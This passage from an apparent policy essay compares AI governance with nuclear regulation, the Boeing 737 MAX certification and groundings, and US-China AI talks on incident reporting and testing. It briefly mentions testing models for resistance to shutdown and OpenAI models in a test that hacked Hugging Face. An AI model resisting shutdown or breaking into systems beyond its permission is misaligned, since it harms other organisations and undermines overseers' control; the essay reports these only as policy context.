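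But American developers have no enforceable duty to report such incidents to Washington, so what the US government can share through the channel depends on what companies choose to disclose. Walkerton's health officials similarly depended on a private laboratory that had no enforceable duty to report to them.

Governments also have reason to keep quiet, because an honest report of a serious incident would show a rival what a model can do and where its developer's security failed. Without a definition of an incident, an official who would rather say nothing can always decide that an event was not serious enough to report. A short agreed list of reportable incidents would make silence harder to excuse. It might include any case of an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country, or any theft of a frontier model's parameters.

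The exchange on testing would be valuable because if American and Chinese testers measured hacking ability or resistance to shutdown in the same way, each government could understand the other's results, and a later agreement could refer to them. But a country can share best practices for testing without revealing what its own tests found. Each side will probably also hold back some methods, since a good test of hacking ability gives developers a target to train towards.

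The United States can check China's models more easily than China can check American ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so American officials can download them and run their own tests. The leading American developers keep their best models closed, so Chinese testers can at most query them from outside, and American companies and officials try to restrict even that. Neither government can see what the other country's developers are running internally.

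### Why the military promise came first

If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but at the same meeting they could not say what "minimum guardrails" for AI in general would be. The military agreement may seem surprising, since the EU's members excluded military AI from the AI Act.

Both governments give up very little by promising to keep humans in charge of the gravest military decisions. Presidents and generals want to decide for themselves when to start a war, and a machine that could launch a major attack on its own would take that decision away from them. China's Communist Party, which insists on its control of the army, has at least as much reason to refuse such a machine as the Pentagon does. Each side would therefore want to keep the promise even if it suspected the other of cheating. A limit on AI development is harder to keep,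 because a country that observes it while its rival cheats falls behind.

Bessent similarly said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". It also leaves companies alone, so neither government has to delay a product, upset investors or admit foreign inspectors to a laboratory. The new promise would extend one that Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

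Both militaries could also interpret the wording loosely. "Major" might cover an invasion or a missile strike but not a swarm of drones, an automatic air defence system or a cyberattack. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or approves a machine's recommendation within seconds. An outside observer couldn't tell which had happened, or whether a weapon's autonomous mode was on.

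If automated forces react faster than human officers can, a country that keeps the military promise and insists on human approval may lose battles to one that does not. The goal of competitiveness would then conflict with the safety constraint, as it already does in the development of frontier models. For now, the agreement shows that the two governments can settle a safety question when their goals do not conflict, but it is weak evidence of what they would do otherwise.

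### A first step or a sideshow

The case for optimism is that the talks became more concrete. In May Trump could report only a vague phrase. By September the governments had a dialogue and a planned channel, and in November Bessent named subjects for the dialogue, including testing models before release. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts thought the dialogue might be the September meeting's most consequential result. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. Officials who already know each other could act faster after a serious accident, when their leaders might suddenly want limits.

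Pessimists can point out that nobody has given up anything, since American and Chinese developers can train and release the same models, at the same speed, as they could have without the three meetings. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions left open in September, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after Shenzhen. Talks can even do some harm if they let leaders claim to be dealing with the danger while they go on racing.

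The pessimists describe the present better. The talks have so far not affected the race, and the only binding measure the United States took in those weeks was meant to hold China back. But the optimists' claim is about the future, and three meetings in seven months can't refute it. Their case would become much stronger if the two governments published a definition of an incident, if one of them reported an accident of its own through the channel, or if they exchanged test results as well as methods. None of these steps would require either country to slow down, so if the governments won't take even these, there is little reason to expect them to accept limits on development.

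Their next chance is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year. In late November, NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), published by an American committee on relations with China, still expected the meeting to take place. AI may not get much time there, because the two countries' trade truce expires on January 10 and they have yet to finalise the tariff cuts they have discussed since the spring. The United States, which is hosting, has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. That leaves little room for the global pact the EU wants, so any progress on AI will probably have to come from Trump and Xi.

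## Nuclear power: taking promotion away from the regulator

A state that can't agree on limits with its rivals can still try to resolve the conflict between its own goals. The usual method is to take the job of promoting an industry away from the agency that regulates it. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974, and Japan did it in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. The American government wanted nuclear power as much afterward as before. The Japanese government planned for a time to phase it out but later returned to it.

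### A regulator born in a race

In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. He meant a race to build civilian power stations, and he feared that if the Soviets won, countries short of electricity would side with them. Forecasts of energy demand showed no immediate need for reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by historians at the American nuclear regulator, attributes the urgency mostly to the fear of falling behind other nations.

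Congress responded to concerns about competitiveness with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies. The act gave the AEC one of the best-known dual mandates, which was to encourage the new industry while protecting the public from it.

The AEC's commissioners cared about safety, partly because an accident could destroy the industry. But they also worried that strict rules would discourage investors. In 1956 a company applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, near Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway, by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before starting the reactor. One commissioner who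 voted for the permit explained that waiting "might delay a very important program". Murray, who had warned of the race, voted against it.

Congressional staff then considered splitting the Atomic Energy Commission but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a basis in law and made its reports on licence applications public.

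### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core with more water before the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s the AEC treated this system as one safeguard among several, because it expected the concrete containment building to hold the radioactivity even if the core melted. Then utilities began ordering much larger reactors. In 1967 an AEC task force conceded that a molten core might break through the containment, so public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling.

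Nobody had tested emergency cooling at close to full scale. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho for that purpose, but the project suffered from weak management, a change of design and a shortage of money. The AEC caused part of the shortage itself by moving funds from safety research on existing reactor types to the fast breeder reactor, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal". It did so over the objections of the ACRS and its own regulatory staff.

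In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments. They heated a mock core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the emergency coolant, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The results showed that the methods engineers used to predict such an accident could be badly wrong, though the model differed from a real reactor in many ways and so didn't show that emergency cooling would fail in one.

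The news was awkward for the AEC because utilities and the congressional committee that oversaw the agency wanted faster licensing, and Seaborg was asking President Richard Nixon to back the breeder. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the committee. It gave a task force a month to study the problem, but decided to publish "interim" safety criteria before the task force had finished. The head of regulation announced the criteria on June 19, 1971, and said he was confident that they would keep the core temperature under control.

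The criteria forced some plants to run at lower power. But scientists in the AEC's own laboratories doubted that the criteria were adequate, as did the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. The AEC had to hold public hearings, which took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule, at the end of 1973, made small but important changes, such as lowering the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

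The AEC's staff believed that the existing designs were basically sound, and they may have been right. When the Idaho test reactor finally simulated the accident with a nuclear core, in December 1978, the core stayed cooler than the safety calculations had predicted. But the AEC could not have known this in 1971, partly because it had spent the money elsewhere. As in Ontario before the Walkerton outbreak, the clearest damage from having a second goal was to the feedback the regulator received. The goal of promoting nuclear power delayed the tests that would have settled the question, and then gave officials a reason to hide the results they had.

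### The split

By 1971 the AEC's leaders had begun to see the problem. James Schlesinger, who succeeded Seaborg that year, told industry executives not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He thought promotion had been justified while nuclear power was getting started, but that the industry was now nearly mature and the AEC should be a referee.

Critics of nuclear power had long wanted to separate regulation from promotion. Nixon, who supported nuclear power, also came to favor the split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Development went to a separate energy research agency, which became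 part of the Department of Energy in 1977. In 1996, Congress also removed promotion from the aviation regulator's mandate.

The reform passed because people who wanted more caution and people who wanted more reactors could both vote for it. It also came when the United States was comfortably ahead and by far the leading supplier of nuclear fuel and materials to other countries. The reform is therefore weak evidence that a government would separate promotion from regulation while a rival was catching up.

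The change was substantive. Under the AEC, the commissioners could overrule their regulatory staff for the sake of development. The NRC had the final say on safety questions and no breeder programme to protect.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity got out.

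President Jimmy Carter appointed an inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given overall safety primary consideration. One of the NRC's own commissioners told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The details support this fairly well:

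- The NRC could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the ACRS asked for further study of possible accidents before the new reactor at Three Mile Island began commercial operation. NRC staff called the question generic, and the reactor got its licence two years later with the question still open.
- The NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but industry opposition delayed them. Poor instruments added to the confusion in the control room in 1979.
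- The NRC's chairman told a congressional committee that the agency had not imposed stricter emergency plans on operating plants because it had to balance cost against safety. The committee found no significant cost.
- Full safety reviews came after a company had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, which made it hard to order major changes.

Bad management explains some of the NRC's failures at least as well as a wish to help the industry. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling during an incident, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The NRC published an account under the heading "valve malfunction" that did not mention the operators' actions. An inspector raised the matter in 1978 but made no progress for about five months. He finally met with two of the commissioners a week before the Three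 Mile Island accident. A warning about operator training would have cost the plants little, so a wish to help the industry would have been a weak reason not to issue one.

The NRC carried on the licensing and rule-making that the AEC's regulatory staff had done for two decades, so the AEC's priorities unsurprisingly outlasted the new law. They changed more after the accident, when the NRC stopped issuing operating licences until 1980, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, tightened operator training and set up an office to study incidents across the industry. An agency with a duty to promote nuclear power would have found a licensing pause much harder to justify.

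### Putting the second goal back

Congress revisited the split between promoting and regulating nuclear power fifty years after making it. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Read strictly, this wording still allows the NRC to require any safety measure that is necessary.

Trump read Congress's directive more broadly in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which he signed on May 23, 2025. He wrote that, as Congress had directed, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". He told the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security when making licensing decisions. It also had to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, cut staff,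 and rewrite its regulations by late November 2026.

The government was also racing to lead in nuclear power again. Trump wanted "lasting American dominance in the global nuclear energy market" and four times as much nuclear capacity by 2050. He named AI among the industries that would need the electricity, so the AI race now gives the government a reason to loosen regulation of reactors too.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) described the aim as "balancing safety concerns" with the benefits of nuclear energy. In Leveson's terms, this treats safety as a goal that can be traded against others rather than as a constraint. The law still limits such trade-offs. The Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection of the public, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may consider cost only for measures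 that go beyond adequate protection, not when it decides what protection is adequate. An executive order can still change who makes that decision, though it can't change the statute.

Trump also had influence over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In June 2025 he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. An earlier order had required independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy in June 2026 while arguing that soaring demand for power required faster licensing. In his words, "Independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026).

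By the autumn of 2026 the NRC was extensively revising its rules. In a letter of September 18, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They supported efficient regulation but asked whether anyone had assessed the combined effect of the changes on safety. One proposal, a rewrite of reactor licensing, was 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

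Much of this had yet to be carried out. In October the NRC completed what gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Companies may now support an application with test data and analyses from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has already authorised. The NRC expects this to make its reviews more efficient, but it must still assess the safety of each commercial project itself. Repeating good tests would be wasteful, but the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the regulator will rely more on evidence from the part of the government that wants the reactors built.

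In November the NRC narrowed the work of the ACRS to new kinds of reactor, emerging safety issues and other important questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. Under these limits, the committee would presumably still have examined the Detroit breeder, which was novel. It is less clear that it would have reviewed the new reactor at Three Mile Island, where it asked for further study during the application for an operating licence.

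The most disputed change concerns radiation. Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep doses below fixed limits and, beneath those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable". In July the NRC proposed replacing the second requirement with specific measures that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that Nieh said the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the limits would stay the same. But the senators pointed out that the proposal would let plants average some workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, ask for higher limits for the public. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the NRC was still preparing to finalize the change in late August.

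Rasmussen's account of drift under cost pressure explains why the old requirement may be worth keeping even if it is vague. A duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable constantly counters that drift. Under the new scheme, most of the resistance to it would begin only when doses neared the limit.

### The case against too much caution

Supporters of the reforms argue that the NRC had made the opposite mistake. Trump complained in his order that it tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the harm of doing without nuclear power. Other ways of making electricity also kill people, mostly through air pollution. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal and other fossil fuels replaced much of the lost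 power. A nuclear regulator left to itself may well be too strict, because it gets blamed for an accident but not for deaths near a coal plant that a reactor could have replaced.

This is a good reason for a legislature to tell a safety agency to count the harm its own delays cause. It is a weaker reason to make the agency consider national dominance, which has nothing to do with whether a reactor is safe.

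Trump's evidence against the NRC is also weaker than it looks. He noted that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, and that only two of those the NRC had authorised since then had entered commercial operation. But Walker and Wellock report that utilities had stopped ordering plants after 1978, and the NRC could not license reactors that nobody wanted to build. In the nine years after August 1980 it gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received their construction permits in the 1970s. Expensive regulation was probably one reason the orders stopped, as a supporter can argue, but high construction costs and public fear after Three Mile Island also mattered.

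The radiation dispute is about the present rules' assumption that any dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size. This is hard to settle. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that at low doses it is very difficult to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. Trump called the assumption unsound. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon it, and since then the science has changed much less than the president's instructions have. The competitiveness goal is therefore the likelier explanation for the NRC's change of mind, even if the new rule turns out to do little harm.

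### Japan

Japan set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan imports most of its fuel, so the ministry's main concern was a secure energy supply. This arrangement was hard to reconcile with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which Japan had joined in the 1990s. The convention's members promise an effective separation between their regulators and any body that promotes nuclear energy, but they enforce this only by reviewing each other's reports.

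In June 2007, at Japan's invitation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team to review NISA. The team praised much of what it saw but asked Japan to clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body. It judged that NISA was in effect independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested that the law could show this more clearly. The government kept NISA within the ministry, and Japan did not host the usual follow-up review before the accident.

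On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. An independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had led to it. TEPCO and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk but gave no specific order. The Nuclear Safety Commission had told companies that they need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification. The inquiry found that NISA's place within a ministry that promoted nuclear power made these problems worse.

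The IAEA's team could look, compare and advise, but it could not order Japan to move NISA, publish a ranking that would embarrass the government, or return without an invitation. It also misjudged the most important point, or at least put it very gently. The team needed Japan's consent, which gave it a reason to be polite, and the IAEA has a dual mandate of its own under its statute, to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to set safety standards.

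In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Senior officials who join its staff are not supposed to return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault underneath, the first such refusal under its post-Fukushima standards.

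The IAEA reviewed the new authority in 2016 and recommended a more flexible inspection system. Parliament changed the law the next year. The IAEA had no more power than in 2007, but the government now wanted to restore public trust.

In Japan, the goal of promoting nuclear power has also begun to shape reactor regulation again. In 2023, worried about energy prices and climate targets, parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the nuclear safety law to an electricity law that the economy ministry administers. Reactors can now run beyond 60 years if they have spent time shut down. The regulator still has to check their condition, but one of its five commissioners voted against the change, saying it was not being made for the sake of safety.

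### What a split can settle

Separating regulation from promotion removes the agency's conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission's members set reactor cooling standards in 1971 while they were asking the president to fund breeder reactors. Their successors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no such request to protect, and Japan's new regulator can refuse to let a reactor restart without answering to the ministry that wants it running. The three AI bills in Congress would give up this advantage by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, much as Japan put its former nuclear regulator, NISA, in its economy ministry.

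Taking promotion away from the regulator still leaves the president and the legislature with a conflict between promoting the industry and regulating it. In the American case, the regulator's staff, procedures and advisory panels were the easiest things to change, because a president could order changes within months. The statutory duty of adequate protection has lasted longest, along with the court's ruling that the regulator cannot consider cost in deciding what that duty requires. A law that names the harms an AI developer must prevent, and forbids the regulator to weigh them against the country's lead in AI, would probably survive more changes of government than a new agency with a general instruction to keep AI safe. Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

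## The Boeing 737 MAX: foreign regulators acted first

Congress also ended the duty of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft, to promote aviation. Two decades later the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China, the European Union and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. They had no authority over the FAA and could only ban the plane from their own airspace, but that grounded most of the fleet. The case is therefore a test of how much other states can do in place of a higher authority.

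The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the FAA a dual mandate much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* reports that the mandate drew criticism after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996. Congress responded that year with a law with a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". The change may have been mostly in wording. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, pointed to a note in which the lawmakers said they were replacing "promote" with "encourage" and did not intend to change the way they did business. Her remark comes from a PBS account quoted in an online forum thread, *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*.

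### Racing Airbus

The pressure to compete reached the FAA mainly through Boeing. In December 2010 its European rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. Boeing was planning a completely new aircraft, and the head of its airliner business told staff in January 2011 that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. One analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

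This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They found that the race with Airbus shaped many later decisions:

- Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule.
- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money.
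- Managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost.
- Boeing had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator. With Southwest's orders and options, this could have cost between $200 million and nearly $400 million.
- In June 2018 a senior supervisor at the 737 factory warned of safety problems caused by schedule pressure. When he said the military would stop production in such a case, the manager allegedly replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

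The Southwest contract gave Boeing a reason to play down a new piece of software. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines higher and further forward. This affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it back up.

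At a June 2013 meeting, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

### What the FAA did not know

The FAA has delegated some of its certification work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, as other countries' regulators also do. Selected Boeing employees check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules. The FAA is supposed to review new and safety-critical designs itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to supervise some 1,500 of these employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

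The House committee found that important facts about MCAS never reached the FAA, or reached it too late. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

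In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. In 2017 Boeing also discovered that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It kept this from the FAA and the airlines for more than a year.

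No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, a gap in reporting much like the one at Walkerton.

The FAA lacked information, but its managers also overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on at least two safety questions, about the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The committee described the FAA's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture, which suggests a conflict of goals. Weakness and confusion also contributed, because the oversight office was small and the FAA's divisions shared little information with one another. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. They may have been right, but that would mean the rules allowed an unsafe plane to be certified.

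### Between the crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive about the danger, but had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft.

In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. This was an extraordinary forecast for a new airliner, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Officials could have reasoned that a few months were a small part of a fleet's lifetime and that pilots now had instructions. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast.

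The FAA did not begin its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019. A draft dated February 8 found no breach of the regulations and called for no corrective action.

### Three days in March

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China ordered its airlines to ground the MAX the next day, and Indonesia also stopped flights, as Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reported. The same day that China acted, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had not received the data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions".

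Australia, Singapore and Britain were among the countries that grounded the aircraft on Tuesday. Katz, Jasper and García Pérez (2019) reported in *Europe Preparing to Ground Boeing 737 Max After U.K. Halts Flights* that a European ban might trigger a global one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then suspended MAX flights in Europe, including commercial flights by foreign airlines, according to AirlineRatings' *Europe, US at odds over 737 MAX groundings*. At 6:10 that evening, acting FAA head Daniel Elwell said that the agency's review "shows no systemic performance issues and provides no basis to order ...". He added that no other regulator had provided data that would justify action.

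By Wednesday Hong Kong, Thailand and Lebanon had joined the bans (Fortune, 2019), as had India (Scott, 2019, *US says 'no basis' to ground Boeing 737 MAX jets after crash*). Canada grounded the aircraft that day. That morning Boeing asked for an urgent call with Bahrami and showed him the flight paths of the two aircraft laid over each other. Boeing's investigator had found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet." The FAA did so at 3 p.m., citing this evidence and newly refined satellite data.

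The FAA's delay probably caused no deaths, because no MAX crashed between Monday and Wednesday. Its worse mistake was leaving the aircraft in service after the first crash, which foreign regulators had also done.

### Why the others moved first

The simplest explanation is that other countries had no stake in Boeing. This fits the order of events, but the early movers also bore costs. Of the 387 MAX aircraft in service, 313 belonged to airlines outside the United States, which now had to park them. The EU is home to Airbus, but Australia and Singapore had no large airliner manufacturer to favour. Foreign regulators also had no stake in Boeing in October 2018, yet they let the aircraft keep flying then.

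The regulators disagreed less about the facts than about the burden of proof. Goh reports that China acted because the Ethiopian crash appeared similar to the Lion Air one. The FAA noted reports of the same similarity on the same day but considered them insufficient. It wanted data showing that the aircraft was dangerous, while the other regulators wanted to know that it was safe before letting it fly. Ethiopia's transport minister later confirmed "clear similarities" between the flight recordings, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

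The FAA's standard is defensible in general, because grounding every aircraft on suspicion would be very expensive. The FAA also acted within hours of seeing Boeing's evidence. But its own analysts had already forecast more crashes, so it had less excuse than its peers for waiting. A conflict of goals could easily go unnoticed when the burden of proof is high, because an official can ask for more data without wanting a dangerous aircraft in the air. The FAA had also certified the MAX itself, so admitting a mistake would have been embarrassing even if Boeing had no foreign rival. Boeing's chief executive defended the aircraft in a call with Trump during those days, though it is unclear whether this affected the FAA.

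Some countries may have had reasons besides safety. Oman Observer's *China’s 737 move shows growing global aviation clout* (2019) notes that China usually follows the FAA and suggests that its independence could give it a bargaining chip in trade talks with Washington. China was also developing a rival to the 737. Other regulators then faced pressure to follow, because a regulator that held out would get the blame for any third crash, so the dozens of bans were not all independent judgments about the aircraft. China's mixed motives did no harm here because its suspicion of the aircraft was correct, but a government could use the same power against a safe foreign product.

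### Letting the aircraft fly again

Foreign regulators could ground the MAX but not fix it themselves. Even China planned to contact the FAA and Boeing before resuming flights, according to Zhao and Zhang (2019). Boeing changed MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, and the FAA lifted its ban in November 2020.

EASA waited until January 2021 to let the aircraft return to service. It had relied heavily on the FAA's original certification, but this time it reviewed MCAS and the rest of the flight controls for itself and ran its own test flights. It accepted the main repair on the conditions that pilots could switch off a false stall warning that might distract them and, for a time, would not use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. At EASA's insistence, Boeing also promised to make the aircraft more resistant to sensor failures, so a foreign regulator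 influenced the design as well as delaying the return to service.

Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, two years later than in Europe. The pandemic had reduced demand, but the delay is also consistent with the suspicion that trade played a part.

The US FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of manufacturing problems. After a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. From September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of data showing consistent production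 quality. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), better factory quality is also crucial to Boeing's plans to build more aircraft.

These certificates cover individual aircraft as they leave the factory. Airways points out that they are separate from design approval, the stage at which the FAA missed the problems with MCAS. The FAA (2026) certified a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August after almost a decade of review, and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments. It is sensible for the FAA to return routine checks to Boeing and examine new designs closely, if it keeps doing so. The FAA was supposed to work that way before the crashes, but it delegated most of the MAX's certification.

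### When peers can replace a higher authority

The 2019 grounding depended on a visible accident, a product that crossed borders, and foreign regulators' power to refuse it entry. AI models meet some of these conditions much more fully than others.

| Condition | 737 MAX | AI model sold abroad | AI model used only inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accident | Two similar crashes, with 346 deaths | Sometimes, but often hard to trace to one model | Only if the harm gets out or somebody reports it |
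| Product crosses borders | 313 of 387 aircraft flew for foreign airlines | Yes | No, though its effects may |
| Power to refuse entry | Governments closed their airspace | Yes for a model on the developer's servers; weak for one with downloadable weights | None over the model itself |

A government can require a foreign developer to stop offering a model in its territory, and the EU's AI Office already has this power. But AI regulators are less likely to have an accident as visible as the crashes of two new airliners. If criminals use AI to hack a hospital, for example, investigators may never learn which model they used.

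Banning an AI model may also harm a country more than grounding an aircraft. Airlines could fly older aircraft while the MAX was grounded, but a country that bans the best AI model may leave its companies and armed forces with a worse one. A country that wants to stay competitive therefore has a reason not to impose a ban. The ban might also provoke American retaliation.

Foreign regulators have little power over a model that only its developer uses. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face are a partial exception, because they harmed another company. But withdrawing OpenAI's public products would not have switched off the models in the test.

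A government could still bar a developer's public models from its market until the company reports what it is running internally. This would give foreign regulators some influence before an accident, and they did not use such influence with the MAX. It would work best for a large market such as the EU, and only if the developer earns enough there to prefer disclosure to leaving.

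## The Basel Accord: a common rule for competing banks

The bans on the 737 MAX ended once Boeing had fixed the aircraft. In banking, countries have used access to their markets to secure a common safety rule that lasts longer. In the 1980s regulators in the rich countries wanted safer banks but feared that stricter rules at home would drive business to foreign rivals. In 1988 twelve countries nevertheless agreed on a minimum level of capital for their international banks, with no authority above them to enforce it.

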